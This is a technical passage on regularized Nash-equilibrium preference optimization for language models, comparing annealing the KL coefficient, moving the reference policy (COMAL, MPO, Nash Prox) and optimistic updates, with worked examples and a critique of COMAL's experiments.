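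The effect of function approximation is harder to isolate. PPO itself may worsen results in tiny games. When Yu and colleagues replaced the original update rule in R-NaD, a method that moves the reference policy, with PPO, results sometimes got worse in Kuhn and Leduc poker but improved in larger games. But Sokota and colleagues' networks still worked when the coefficient was annealed down to 0.05. Running the linear schedule with a table and sampled payoffs, or with a network and exact payoffs, would separate approximation error from sampling noise, but none of these experiments did so.

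The successful network runs also stopped at a larger coefficient than the failed ones. Relative to the range of payoffs, Sokota and colleagues stopped at 0.025, while Yu and colleagues continued to 0.00025. Munos and colleagues used a value between the two, 0.008, for a language model. By this rough comparison, common language-model settings are below the lowest coefficient at which these annealed networks worked. The comparison is rough because a response contains far more decisions than a hand of Kuhn poker.

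## Can the true equilibrium be reached without lowering the coefficient?

The main alternative to annealing keeps τ fixed and updates the reference policy μ instead. The policy trains until it reaches the regularized equilibrium, that policy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. Because τ never shrinks, training never enters the range of small τ where mirror descent spirals outwards.

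Liu and colleagues call their version of this method COMAL and trace it to Nemirovski's conceptual prox method from optimization theory. Wang and colleagues call theirs Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO). Let ρ₀ be μ, and let ρₖ be the policy at the end of round k. If each round solves its regularized game exactly, then

ρₖ(y) ∝ ρₖ₋₁(y) · exp(P(y ≻ ρₖ) / τ).

This is the implicit update that Cen and colleagues start from, with no penalty and a step size of 1/τ. When the reference moves, τ only determines how far each round goes, whereas with a fixed reference it determines where training ends.

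### Why each round gets closer

The regularized equilibrium π_τ satisfies KL(π_τ, μ) + KL(π⋆, π_τ) ≤ KL(π⋆, μ) for every true equilibrium π⋆. This holds for any reference policy, so in round k it becomes

KL(π⋆, ρₖ) ≤ KL(π⋆, ρₖ₋₁) − KL(ρₖ, ρₖ₋₁).

For any τ, the distance to every true equilibrium therefore falls by at least as much as the policy moves. Liu and colleagues point out that τ can be set separately in each round and need not decrease.

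Adding up the rounds shows that the total movement is at most KL(π⋆, μ), so the movement per round shrinks to zero. If a round leaves a policy unchanged, all the responses it uses must win equally often against it. Such a policy may not be an equilibrium, because a response with zero probability might still beat it. Suppose response d ties with both e and f, while f beats e 90% of the time. An even mix of d and e is then a fixed point, although f beats it 70% of the time.

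Liu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that some true equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the initial model can produce. The distance to that equilibrium never grows, so no response's probability can shrink to zero, and the last iterate converges to a true equilibrium. The theorem gives no convergence rate.

They call the assumption mild, and it is weaker than the bounds on log-probability ratios in earlier papers. But it is still demanding for text, because a single string of gibberish that loses to some equilibrium violates it. The assumption in Zeng and colleagues' annealing theorem is demanding for the same reason.

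Wang and colleagues assume only that the starting reference gives every response positive probability. Their proof relies on each round reducing the distance by at least some fixed amount until the policy is close to an equilibrium. They take this amount to be the minimum reduction over a set of policies, but that set can include the even mix of d and e, where the reduction is zero. The proof therefore appears to have a gap when no equilibrium uses every response. The theorem may still be true in such games, and in this example the method converges from any start that uses all three responses.

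A weaker guarantee needs no assumption about the equilibrium's support. Applying the exact win-rate formula for π_τ to each round and adding the results makes most of the terms cancel. For any rival π′, the average of P(π′ ≻ ρₖ) over T rounds is at most

1/2 + (τ/T) KL(π′, μ).

This is the bound for a fixed reference with τ/T in place of τ. However, it applies to the average of the T policies, so using that average would require serving all of them.

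### After T rounds, the coefficient is effectively τ/T

Multiplying the formulas for all the rounds gives

log(ρ_T(y) / μ(y)) = (1/τ) Σₖ P(y ≻ ρₖ) + constant,

where the constant is the same for every response. The sum is T times the win rate of y against ρ̄, the average of the T policies, so

ρ_T(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ ρ̄) / (τ/T)).

The regularized equilibrium for μ at coefficient τ/T has the same formula, except that its win rates are against the policy itself. After ten rounds at τ = 0.1, the original reference therefore has the same weight as in the equilibrium at 0.01. If τ varies, the effective coefficient is 1/(1/τ₁ + … + 1/τ_T), and rounds with a smaller τ count more in the average. The effective coefficient falls with each round even if τ rises, and it goes to zero unless τ rises so fast that the sum of 1/τₖ converges.

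Moving the reference thus weakens the pull toward μ, as annealing the coefficient would, and gives up the closeness to μ that Munos and colleagues wanted from the penalty.

But the different opponent matters. The table shows the three-response game starting from μ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), with each round solved exactly at τ = 0.1. The last column keeps μ fixed and uses the matching coefficient, 0.1/T.

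| Rounds T | Policy after T rounds (a, b, c) | Best rival's win rate | Best rival's win rate with μ fixed at 0.1/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.275, 0.280, 0.445) | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| 2 | (0.359, 0.239, 0.402) | 52.5% | 51.8% |
| 3 | (0.380, 0.258, 0.362) | 50.7% | 51.3% |
| 5 | (0.363, 0.276, 0.361) | 50.1% | 50.9% |
| 10 | (0.364, 0.273, 0.364) | 50.0% | 50.5% |

The fixed reference gives a policy closer to the equilibrium after two rounds, but its bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/T. With the moving reference, each round eventually cuts the remaining deviation to about 43% of its previous size, and the policy spirals in toward the equilibrium in much smaller circles each time.

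### Ties and noise

When some equilibrium gives every response positive probability, every true equilibrium ties with every response. The inequality for KL(π⋆, ρₖ) then becomes an equality, so each round reduces the distance to every equilibrium by the same amount. The equilibrium closest to μ at the start therefore stays closest to the policy, and the policy converges to it, as it does under annealing.

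When a game has more than one equilibrium, annealing τ and moving the reference can end at different ones. In the game with d, e and f, any mix of d and f is an equilibrium. Annealing from a uniform μ ends with half d and half f. Moving the reference at τ = 0.1 ends with about 44% d and 56% f, because f gains probability while it is beating e and nothing later reverses the gain.

Sampling noise accumulates in the same way. In the earlier example of two tied wordings, with η = 0.2, τ = 0.1 and μ fixed, the noise in their log-odds levelled off at a standard deviation of 0.1. If the reference moves every 25 updates, each round adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.08, and the next round starts from the result. After 100 rounds the standard deviation is about 0.8, and a typical split between the two wordings is 69% to 31%.

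The drift does not affect the win rate, since the wordings tie, but it continues as long as training does. A run that moves its reference can therefore lose variety among equally good answers purely by chance. An annealed run has a similar problem once τ is small, but it can stop at a chosen τ, which limits the noise.

### How long should each round last?

A practical run cannot solve every round exactly. Liu and colleagues prove convergence for approximate solutions if the KL error at the end of round t is at most a constant divided by t⁴. Mirror descent converges linearly within a round, so the number of updates needed in round t grows only as log t.

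However, the constant is tiny. For the three-response game, their formula allows an error of about 10⁻²⁴ in the first round. At τ = 0.1, reaching that error takes about 5,400 updates at their guaranteed rate.

Their own test on this game used far shorter rounds, with 200 rounds of 25 updates each. It set τ = 0.1 and the step size η = 0.3, which is above the limit of about 0.196 in their theorem for the inner solver. COMAL still reached the true equilibrium, while INPO with the same τ and η did not. The result was the same when they replaced exact win rates with many sampled preferences.

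A linear approximation near the equilibrium explains why the short rounds worked. With these settings, a short round of 25 updates shrinks a small deviation by about 12%, compared with 57% for an exact round. Short rounds still make the deviation ten times smaller every 17 rounds, or about 430 updates.

The rounds cannot be arbitrarily short, because in the same approximation deviations grow if the reference moves after fewer than about ten updates. With one update per round, the reference always equals the current policy, so the penalty has no effect and the method becomes plain mirror descent. Moving the reference too often therefore fails for the same reason as lowering τ too far, even if τ stays positive.

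Choosing τ involves a similar trade-off. For the three-response game, the next table compares the progress made by an exact round with the computation needed to solve it, using the largest step size Liu and colleagues allow.

| τ | Deviation left after an exact round | Rounds for a tenfold reduction | Updates that guarantee halving the error within a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 108 | 2 |
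| 0.1 | 43% | 2.7 | 70 |
| 0.01 | 4.8% | 0.8 | 6,900 |

With a small τ, training takes few rounds, but each is very long. Since the final equilibrium no longer depends on how small τ is, there is little reason to use a small one, and lowering τ over time would mostly slow training.

Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to tell when a policy has reached the regularized equilibrium, so they move the reference after each round of a fixed number of updates, a rule they credit to Abe and colleagues. Their proof that this rule converges lets the number of updates per round go to infinity. They also prove that the duality gap falls like 1/√N after N rounds, but that proof replaces the KL penalty with a squared-distance penalty.

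### Variants of the method

NashPG, which Yu and colleagues prefer to annealing, also moves the reference. It needs no schedule for τ, but someone still has to decide when to move the reference.

Payoff-perturbation methods subtract the penalty τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) from the win rate of each response y, then run ordinary mirror descent on the result. Wang and colleagues restate a theorem by Sokota and colleagues showing that this is equivalent to the magnetic update with a converted step size. The equivalence assumes exact updates, so neural networks trained with the two methods may behave differently.

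Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use a moving reference for another purpose. Their method keeps the penalty towards μ and adds a second penalty, with weight ν, towards the policy from the previous round. Player π's payoff against π′ becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) − ν KL(π, πₖ),

plus the same two penalties on π′. The two penalties together act like a single one with coefficient τ + ν, towards a geometric mixture of μ and πₖ. Once the policy stops moving, the second penalty has no effect. The method therefore converges to the regularized equilibrium for τ, which is still biased.

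The second penalty lets the convergence proof for neural policies cover small values of τ. Tiapkin and colleagues first analyse plain self-play with policy gradients, in which a network trains against its current self. Their proof for this method requires τ to exceed a threshold that depends on how sharply the policy responds to its parameters. They don't know whether the threshold is real or an artefact of the proof, but performance did not improve steadily in their experiments with a small coefficient. Adding ν raises the total coefficient above the threshold, so their theorem for the combined method doesn't require a minimum τ.

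A small τ can still require more rounds and more accurate solutions. In each round, the guaranteed KL distance to the regularized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 + τ/(2ν), down to a floor proportional to the error in each round's solution divided by τ². With ν = 10τ, a tenfold reduction takes about 47 rounds. If ν has to stay fixed for stability, halving τ roughly doubles the number of rounds, and each round must be solved four times as accurately to keep the same floor.

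The practical version, Nash Prox, avoids sudden changes of reference by using a running average of the network's weights as the reference. Tiapkin and colleagues tested it with ν = 10τ on randomly generated preference games in which a network chose an action for each context. Averaged over 25 runs, Nash Prox came closer to the regularized equilibrium than Nash-MD, Online IPO (a form of self-play policy gradient) and Zhou and colleagues' extragradient method, EGPO. They conclude that EGPO's two-step update was not enough to stabilize a neural policy.

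Nash Prox could be combined with annealing by lowering τ in stages while ν keeps each round stable. This would address the instability at small τ while keeping the fixed reference. The theorems cover only a constant τ, so this remains a conjecture.

### Dropping the penalty altogether

Optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU) needs neither a penalty nor a separate reference. Liu and colleagues give a form that uses only the last two policies:

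πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(η [2P(y ≻ πₜ) − P(y ≻ πₜ₋₁)]).

The bracketed term approximates the implicit update by assuming that the latest change in win rates will repeat. OMWU can therefore be seen as moving the reference at every update and replacing the inner loop with this prediction.

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* proves that OMWU converges linearly to a true equilibrium after a burn-in period. The theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability and that the step size is below 1/(2L), where L is the largest margin by which any response beats another. An earlier proof by Wei and colleagues assumed a unique equilibrium, and its bounds depended exponentially on the inverse of the smallest equilibrium probability, while the new bounds depend on it only polynomially.

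In the three-response game, L is 0.4, so any step size below 1.25 qualifies. At η = 1, small deviations shrink by 2.3% per update in the linear approximation, or tenfold every 98 updates. At the step size of 0.3 from the COMAL test, OMWU takes about 1,170 updates for the same reduction and COMAL takes 430, so OMWU's advantage here comes from being able to use larger steps.

Polynomial dependence can still be severe. If p is the smallest probability in the equilibrium, the guaranteed rate is proportional to p³ and the bound on the burn-in grows like 1/p⁶. Reducing p from 3/11 to 1/1,000, with everything else unchanged, divides the guaranteed rate by about 20 million and multiplies the burn-in bound by about 400 trillion. According to the paper, neither bound is tight.

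The paper cites *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024), which shows that the last policy of OMWU and many related methods can converge arbitrarily slowly, even with two actions per player. This is consistent with linear convergence in each game, because the rate depends on the game and can be arbitrarily small.

OMWU can be slow because its log-probabilities add up every past win rate, so a response that lost for a long time needs a long run of wins to recover. A penalty towards a fixed μ gradually erases old payoffs and limits the spread of log(π/μ) to 1/τ. Moving the reference removes that limit, as the sum of win rates in ρ_T shows. Methods that move the reference may therefore be slow in some games for the same reason, although the theorems above do not settle this.

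### Iteration counts

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* compares how many iterations each method needs to reduce the duality gap to δ, ignoring constants and most logarithmic factors. It also notes whether each method needs nested optimization, which means minimizing an inner loss with many gradient steps for each policy update.

| Method | Penalty | Iterations for a gap of δ | Nested optimization |
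|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | Fixed τ, moving reference | 1/δ² | Yes |
| EGPO | Small τ, fixed reference | 1/δ | No |
| OMWU | None | log(1/δ) | No |

All three results apply to the last policy. For δ = 0.01, the formulas give 10,000, 100 and about 5 iterations, but the last number is misleading because OMWU's burn-in and rate depend strongly on the game. MPO's rate matches the 1/√N theorem, whose proof does not cover the KL penalty. COMAL has no entry because its theorem does not include a rate.

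The same paper tested these methods on random preference games, with 10 responses for tabular policies and 100 for neural ones. The regularized methods used a coefficient of 0.001. With tabular policies, OMWU's gap fell linearly in every game, while the regularized methods' gaps levelled off at a value that depended on the coefficient. OMWU also did best with neural policies.

MPO and the other nested methods failed to converge, even after an extensive search over settings, and took 3 to 10 times as long to run. They used only ten inner gradient steps per update, which may have been too few, according to the paper. The failure is therefore weak evidence against moving the reference, but it shows how much the method depends on solving its inner problems well.

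## How is the coefficient changed inside a language-model training loss?

The updates discussed so far assign a new probability to every response at once, but a language model changes only through gradient steps on a loss. In most such losses, τ appears together with the step size η, often as a product. Lowering τ can therefore mean several changes, some of which destabilize training.

### INPO's loss on pairs of responses

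In each iteration of INPO, the current policy πₜ generates pairs of responses, and a preference model picks the winner w and the loser l of each pair. For a candidate next policy π, define

h(w, l) = log(π(w)/π(l)) − ητ log(μ(w)/μ(l)) − (1−ητ) log(πₜ(w)/πₜ(l)).

The loss is the average of (h(w, l) − η/2)². In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, η is the inverse of the step size, so the weight on μ is written there as τ/η.

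The target is η/2 for narrow and clear wins alike, because the averaging happens across labels. If y beats y′ 60% of the time, the target for the log-odds of y over y′ is η/2 in 60% of comparisons and −η/2 in the rest, which averages 0.1η. Fitting all the pairs together also averages over opponents, and the loss has a single minimizer:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ μ(y)^(ητ) · πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ)).

This is mirror descent on the regularized game. The normalizing constant cancels in the log-odds, so training never has to sum over all possible responses. But Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RSPO* that contrastive losses like this one can widen the gap between the winning and losing responses without making the winning response more likely.

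The derivation requires both responses in a pair to be random samples from πₜ. The INPO experiments instead used the best and worst of eight samples, and this kind of selection can change the effective τ. Suppose there are only two responses, and the better one wins 60% of the time. Labels sampled at that rate raise its log-odds by 0.1η per update. If selection makes it the winner every time, the rise is 0.5η, while the pull towards μ stays the same. The policy then settles at the same point as it would with sampled labels and a τ five times smaller.

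### Three ways to lower τ

One update of the three-response game shows why the step size matters. Let μ be (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) as before, let the current policy be uniform, and set η = 2 and τ = 0.1, so that ητ = 0.2. Against the uniform policy, a wins 46.7% of the time, b 50% and c 53.3%. The current policy contributes the same factor to every response, which leaves these weights:

- for a: 0.2^0.2 · exp(2 × 0.467) = 1.84
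- for b: 0.5^0.2 · exp(2 × 0.5) = 2.37
- for c: 0.3^0.2 · exp(2 × 0.533) = 2.28

Dividing by their sum gives (0.284, 0.364, 0.352). The table compares this update with three ways of lowering τ to 0.01. The last column shows how much each update changes a small deviation from the regularized equilibrium.

| Setting | τ | η | ητ | Next policy (a, b, c) | Small deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
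| Original | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | (0.284, 0.364, 0.352) | Shrink by 10% |
| Same η | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 | (0.309, 0.336, 0.355) | Grow by 7% |
| Same ητ | 0.01 | 20 | 0.2 | (0.134, 0.314, 0.552) | Grow more than fourfold |
| Same η/τ | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 | (0.331, 0.334, 0.336) | Shrink by 0.1% |

Holding η fixed shrinks the exponent on μ, which weakens the pull towards μ but leaves the policy's response to win rates unchanged. Holding ητ fixed keeps the exponent the same but increases η tenfold, so the policy moves sharply towards c. Only the last setting remains stable, because it keeps η/τ below about 46, the threshold at which the policy starts to spiral in this game.

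Of the two simpler rules, the theory supports keeping η fixed, but only for optimistic updates with exact win rates. The plain update that INPO approximates has a guarantee only when η ≤ 4τ, so η must eventually fall as τ does. Keeping ητ fixed would be safe only for the idealized implicit update of Cen and colleagues.

The convergence theorem for INPO does not support keeping the product ητ fixed. Its step size, η = 2/(τ(t+2)), is larger for smaller τ, but ητ equals 2/(t+2), which falls with every update. If ητ stays at 1/3 instead, the theorem's error bound levels off at a value proportional to 1/τ². With η fixed, it levels off at a value proportional to 1/τ.

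The published INPO setting has η = 200 and τ of about 0.0017, so η/τ is about 120,000. A policy that reached the loss minimizer at every iteration would be far outside the stability guarantee. A short training pass with a low learning rate may stop well before the minimizer, so the actual step could be much shorter than η implies.

Short runs have few iterations in which τ can matter. In the first iteration πₜ equals μ, so the two powers in the update combine into μ(y) and τ has no effect on the minimizer at a given η. In a three-iteration run like INPO's, τ can therefore affect the minimizer only in the last two. Lowering τ at a fixed ητ raises η, so any resulting change in the first iteration comes from the larger step size.

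### A penalty as a separate term

Tang and colleagues add the penalty to the loss as a term of its own:

average over y from πₜ of [log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − η(P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2)]² + λ KL(π, μ).

They estimate P(y ≻ πₜ) by comparing five sampled responses to each prompt. Because λ doesn't appear inside the squared term, this looks like the easiest loss to anneal. But λ is not the game's τ. Setting the gradient to zero at π = πₜ gives

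log(π(y)/μ(y)) = (2η/λ) P(y ≻ π) + constant,

which is the formula for the regularized equilibrium with τ = λ/(2η). Lowering λ at a fixed η therefore anneals τ, but lowering η at a fixed λ raises τ. To keep η/τ constant while τ falls tenfold, λ has to fall a hundredfold. The convergence result in *RSPO* treats the penalty weight in the mirror-descent update as the game's coefficient, which is correct only when η = 1.

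### Nash-MD has a second control

The language-model version of Nash-MD is a policy-gradient method. The policy π produces a response y, an opponent produces y′, and the gradient is the average of

∇ log π(y) · [P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/μ(y))].

The opponent is again a geometric mixture, proportional to π(y)^(1−β) · μ(y)^β. But Munos and colleagues tune β separately here instead of setting it to ητ, so lowering τ weakens the penalty without changing the opponent's mixing weight.

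This changes where annealing ends. Write π^β for the mixture. The gradient vanishes when

log(π(y)/μ(y)) = P(y ≻ π^β)/τ + constant.

Multiplying both sides by 1−β turns the left side into log(π^β(y)/μ(y)), up to a constant. The mixture π^β is therefore exactly the regularized equilibrium for the coefficient τ/(1−β), and the trained policy is further from μ than the mixture.

If β stays at 0.25 while τ goes to zero in the three-response game, the mixture approaches the true equilibrium (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), but the trained policy approaches about (0.42, 0.21, 0.37). A rival that always gives response a beats this policy 52.6% of the time. Annealing τ alone therefore doesn't bring the trained policy to the true equilibrium, even if training follows the schedule perfectly. Either β has to go to zero as well, or the developer has to deploy the mixture, which requires running two models.

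For text, the relation is only approximate. Sampling from the mixture over whole responses is impractical, so Munos and colleagues average the two models' logits at each token and sample from the result. Each token has its own normalizing constant, which depends on the text so far, so the product of these token mixtures differs from the mixture over whole responses. They leave studying the size of this difference to future work.

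The gradient contains no explicit η, so the learning rate and the number of gradient steps determine how far the policy moves. Tang and colleagues show that, at the current policy, the gradient matches that of a squared loss with a step size of 1/τ, so ητ = 1. Fully minimizing that loss would give a policy proportional to μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ πₜ^β)/τ), which depends on the current policy only through the opponent. Taking many gradient steps on one batch therefore becomes riskier as τ falls. Munos and colleagues take a single step before updating the opponent.

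### MPO anneals the step size

For Magnetic Preference Optimization, Wang and colleagues maximize

average advantage − τ KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₖ),

where ρ is the current reference and πₖ is the policy at iteration k. The advantage is a response's payoff minus a baseline, which reduces noise. Each batch gets a few gradient steps. The coefficient τ stays constant, while the step size falls as η = 1 − k/Tₖ over a round of Tₖ iterations. (For this formula to make sense over several rounds, k has to restart in each one.)

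This moves η/τ in the direction the theory supports. The weight on KL(π, πₖ) rises from 1 towards infinity, so updates become smaller towards the end of the round. The pull towards the regularized equilibrium also fades, and its total over a round is only about half what it would be with η = 1 throughout.

Annealing τ in this loss would mean keeping ρ fixed at the original μ. In the published algorithm, ρ moves after every round and also serves as the opponent during the round. The policy therefore learns a reply to a frozen opponent. Solving such a round exactly would give

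π(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ ρ)/τ),

which is plain mirror descent with a step size of 1/τ. The convergence theorem for moving the reference assumes instead that each round ends at a regularized equilibrium, where the opponent has adapted too. In the practical version, lowering τ lengthens the step between rounds, and in a preference cycle the policy can circle as it does without a penalty.

### Token-level KL and the size of τ

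The KL divergence between two policies over whole responses equals the sum of their next-token divergences, averaged over text that π generates. Wang and colleagues use this sum, which is less noisy than the log-ratio of one sampled response because it averages over every possible next token instead of using only the sampled one. But computing it requires the full next-token distributions of both models.

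Dividing the summed KL penalty by the number of tokens lowers the effective τ. For a 200-token response, a coefficient of 0.01 on the average has the same effect as 0.00005 on the sum. The effective τ also falls as responses get longer. In one of Tang and colleagues' runs, average response length grew by 30% between the first and third iterations, which would have weakened a length-averaged penalty by about 23% even without a schedule.

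The scale of the payoff matters just as much. The MPO pseudocode gives every token the preference probability as its reward, then adds up the later rewards with a discount factor, which is 0.95 in the safety experiments. The total can reach 20 times the preference probability, so if the code follows the pseudocode, the published coefficient of 0.2 corresponds to about 0.01 on the win-rate scale. Wang and colleagues also tried a variant with a coefficient of 0.02 that subtracts the penalty from the reward itself, so that the sum scales both together.

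Whether τ has any effect can depend on how the code estimates KL. The log-ratio log(π(y)/μ(y)), averaged over samples from π, is an unbiased estimate of the divergence. But if the code holds the samples fixed and differentiates this average, the expected gradient is zero, because the average of ∇ log π(y) under π is zero. The reported KL would still look right, but the penalty would only add noise to the gradient. Tang and colleagues avoid this by differentiating half the squared log-ratio, whose expected gradient equals that of the KL divergence.

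In the policy-gradient form, the log-ratio multiplies ∇ log π(y), which also gives the right gradient on average. Munos and colleagues describe reducing the gradient's noise by splitting the log-ratio into one term per token and including in each token's gradient only the terms from that token onwards. INPO needs no KL estimate, because its loss uses the log-probabilities of the actual pairs under μ and πₜ.

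### When to start the next stage

In INPO, each iteration is a natural annealing stage because it collects new responses and starts a new regression. The log-probabilities under μ and πₜ don't change during the iteration, so a program can store them and apply new values of η and τ without running either model again. Lowering τ partway through an iteration would change the regression target while the training pairs still came from the old πₜ.

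Ideally, τ would fall only once the policy was close to the current regularized equilibrium, but common training metrics don't reliably show when this happens. A policy always wins half the time against itself, the INPO loss stays above zero because of random labels, and a win rate against μ can level off while the policy is still circling. MPO avoids the need for a test by using a fixed stage length.

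The equilibrium formula suggests a more direct test. At π_τ, the quantity

P(y ≻ π) − τ log(π(y)/μ(y))

is the same for every response. For the uniform policy in the three-response game at τ = 0.1, it is 0.416 for a, 0.541 for b and 0.523 for c, so the policy still has some way to go. A language-model run could sample several responses per prompt, compare them with one another and measure how much this quantity varies. With yes-or-no labels and seven opponents per response, the noise in each win rate can have a standard deviation of about 0.19, so the test would need many prompts and a correction for noise. It would also miss good responses that the policy never samples, so a plateau doesn't guarantee that the next cut in τ is safe.

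If each epoch is a stage, staged annealing can be implemented with a list of one coefficient per epoch. In a Nash-MD trainer, such as the one in Hugging Face's TRL library, both τ and β need a schedule, for the reason given above. INPO also needs a value of η for each stage.

If a trainer accepts only a constant τ, the developer can restart from the latest checkpoint with a smaller value, as long as the original reference policy μ is loaded separately. Otherwise, software that copies the starting checkpoint as its reference would replace μ with that checkpoint. Restarting can also reset the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer's running averages, which would change the actual step size at the same time as τ.

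## What do language-model experiments show?

No published language-model run appears to lower τ on a schedule inside a preference game, although staged annealing needs little more than a list of coefficients. The most direct test of annealing with a neural network and sampled payoffs is still the Kuhn poker experiment by Yu and colleagues, which ended in divergence.

The evidence from language models is indirect because it comes from runs that compare constant coefficients or move the reference policy. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) go furthest in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, where they reset the reference at every iteration, which leaves no lasting pull towards the original model.

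| Runs | Language model | Coefficient during training | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | Summarization model | Constant, τ = 0.008 | Fixed |
| Liu and colleagues, INPO | Qwen2-1.5B | Constant, τ ≈ 0.0007 or 0.0033 | Fixed |
| Liu and colleagues, COMAL | Qwen2-1.5B | Rises from about 0.0007 to 0.0033 | Moves during training |
| Wang and colleagues, MPO | Gemma-2B, Llama-3-8B | Constant | Moves after each round |
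| Zhou and colleagues, EGPO | Gemma-2-2B | Constant | Fixed |
| Tsai and colleagues, DNO | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Constant, on a different scale | Resets at every iteration |

In their main sweep, Munos and colleagues varied the mixing weight β from 0 to 1 and held τ at 0.008. In theory, the mixtures at β up to 0.75 are regularized equilibria for coefficients up to 0.032, so this sweep raises the effective coefficient. Their RLHF baseline used τ = 0.05, but its penalty is weighed against a reward score instead of a win rate, so comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of the coefficient either.

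### COMAL over 42 iterations

Liu and colleagues ran the longest of these experiments. They split about 64,000 prompts into six parts, used one part per iteration, and trained for up to 42 iterations, or seven passes over the prompts. In each iteration the model generated five responses per prompt, and an 8-billion-parameter preference model selected the best and worst as a training pair. They used the same preference model to evaluate the trained models on the instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard chat benchmark.

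The two INPO runs kept the original reference policy. The COMAL run was the same as the small-penalty INPO run for two passes over the prompts, then replaced the reference with the current policy. Iterative IPO, which is plain mirror descent up to sampling error, was not regularized towards the original model.

| Run | τ | 1/η | Average win rate, best checkpoints | Average win rate, last checkpoints |
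|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO | 0 | 0.002 | 53.6% | 54.8% |
| INPO, large penalty | 0.0033 | 0.01 | 58.2% | 54.8% |
| INPO, small penalty | 0.0007 | 0.002 | 59.2% | 55.1% |
| COMAL | 0.0007, then 0.0033 | 0.002, then 0.01 | 60.9% | 61.0% |

Each average covers scores against seven models, including the model itself, which counts as 50%. The opponents differ between the last two columns, so a rise in the average between them doesn't mean that a model improved.

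COMAL's best checkpoint beat the best small-penalty INPO checkpoint 51.3% to 48.7%. The published percentages match whole numbers of wins out of 805 prompts, so this result is 413 wins to 392. The standard error for 805 comparisons is about 1.8 percentage points, and two equally good models would produce a margin this large nearly half the time. COMAL's 55.2% win rate against the large-penalty run is about 2.9 standard errors from a tie, so chance is a less likely explanation for that result.

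The last checkpoints differ more. COMAL's beat those of the small- and large-penalty runs 56.8% and 58.4% of the time, 3.8 and 4.8 standard errors from a tie. Much of this comes from the INPO runs getting worse. Between the best and last checkpoints, their win rates against the starting model fell from 73.7% to 68.6% with the small penalty and from 77.0% to 70.4% with the large one, while COMAL's stayed at 74.5%. (These errors cover only the choice of test prompts. Repeating the training might change the results more.)

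Liu and colleagues suspect that the INPO runs had started to converge or overfit. A run that had converged to its regularized equilibrium would not decline like this, but overfitting seems plausible after seven passes over the same prompts. A fivefold larger penalty did not prevent the decline, and by the end the average win rate was about the same with no penalty, a small penalty or a large penalty.

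The head-to-head results also give a rough lower bound on the duality gap, which is twice the best rival's win rate, minus one. Based on COMAL's win rates, the gap is at least 0.14 for the last small-penalty checkpoint and at least 0.17 for the large-penalty run, before allowing for sampling error. No rival in the pool beat COMAL more than half the time, but all the rivals came from similar training on the same prompts, and one trained specifically to beat COMAL might do so.

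### What changed when COMAL moved its reference?

When Liu and colleagues moved the reference, they also raised 1/η from 0.002 to 0.01 to make training more stable. If they kept ητ at one third, as in their INPO runs, τ rose from 0.00067 to 0.0033. So the only run in this group that changes its coefficient raises it, whereas annealing would lower it.

The step size η fell fivefold when the reference changed, so COMAL's advantage has at least two possible causes: the new reference and the shorter steps late in training. The large-penalty INPO run doesn't separate them, because it used the shorter steps from the start. The missing control is a small-penalty run that switches to 1/η = 0.01 after two passes and keeps the original reference.

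A weaker pull towards the original model probably isn't the explanation. If COMAL had solved both rounds exactly, the original model would have had the same weight as under a constant coefficient of 1/(1,500 + 300), or about 0.00056, which is only a sixth below the 0.00067 used in the small-penalty run.

### Step sizes far beyond the theorem

The convergence theorem in the COMAL paper requires η ≤ τ/(τ² + 0.5). At the small-penalty setting, the run used η = 500, which is 375,000 times the limit of about 0.0013. At the large-penalty setting, the run used η = 100, which is 15,000 times the limit of about 0.0067.

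The INPO loss has a target of η/2, so with η = 500 the target for each training pair is an enormous increase, about 250, in the winner's log-odds over the loser in one iteration. The policy probably stops far short of this target because each iteration has only about 940 gradient steps and the learning rate is low.

The gradient at the start of an iteration shows what τ does in that case. Let d be the amount by which the winner's log-probability has risen relative to μ, minus the same quantity for the loser. Substituting the current policy into the INPO loss makes the gradient for that pair proportional to

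η (1/2 − τd).

Optimizers such as AdamW rescale gradients, which largely cancels the common factor η, so the penalty's relative effect depends mainly on how τd compares with 1/2. For d = 10, the penalty weakens the push by 1.3% at τ = 0.00067 and by 6.7% at τ = 0.0033. It would cancel the push completely at d = 750 for the smaller τ and d = 150 for the larger.

At first, the pull towards the current policy is stronger than the pull towards μ. Once the log-odds have moved by 10 within an iteration, the pull towards the current policy weakens the push by 4% at η = 500 and by 20% at η = 100. The labels "small" and "large" regularization may therefore describe the length of each step more than the strength of the pull towards μ, at least until the policy is far from μ.

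If the small-penalty INPO run had reached its regularized equilibrium, the bound on a rival's advantage would put COMAL's last checkpoint, which won 56.8% against it, more than 100 nats from μ (nats are the units of KL divergence when it is computed with natural logarithms). A simpler explanation is that the INPO run had not reached its equilibrium. In that case, lowering τ further by annealing would have moved the equilibrium but not fixed the run's failure to reach it.

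Small coefficients can also harm the model before it could start circling. Liu and colleagues varied 1/η in one-iteration runs of IPO and DPO. In these runs, the current policy and μ are the same model, so 1/η is the whole KL coefficient. The table shows win rates against the starting model.

| 1/η | IPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 64.3% | 67.3% |
| 0.01 | 69.1% | 69.4% |
| 0.005 | 68.4% | 65.7% |
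| 0.002 | 68.9% | 61.5% |
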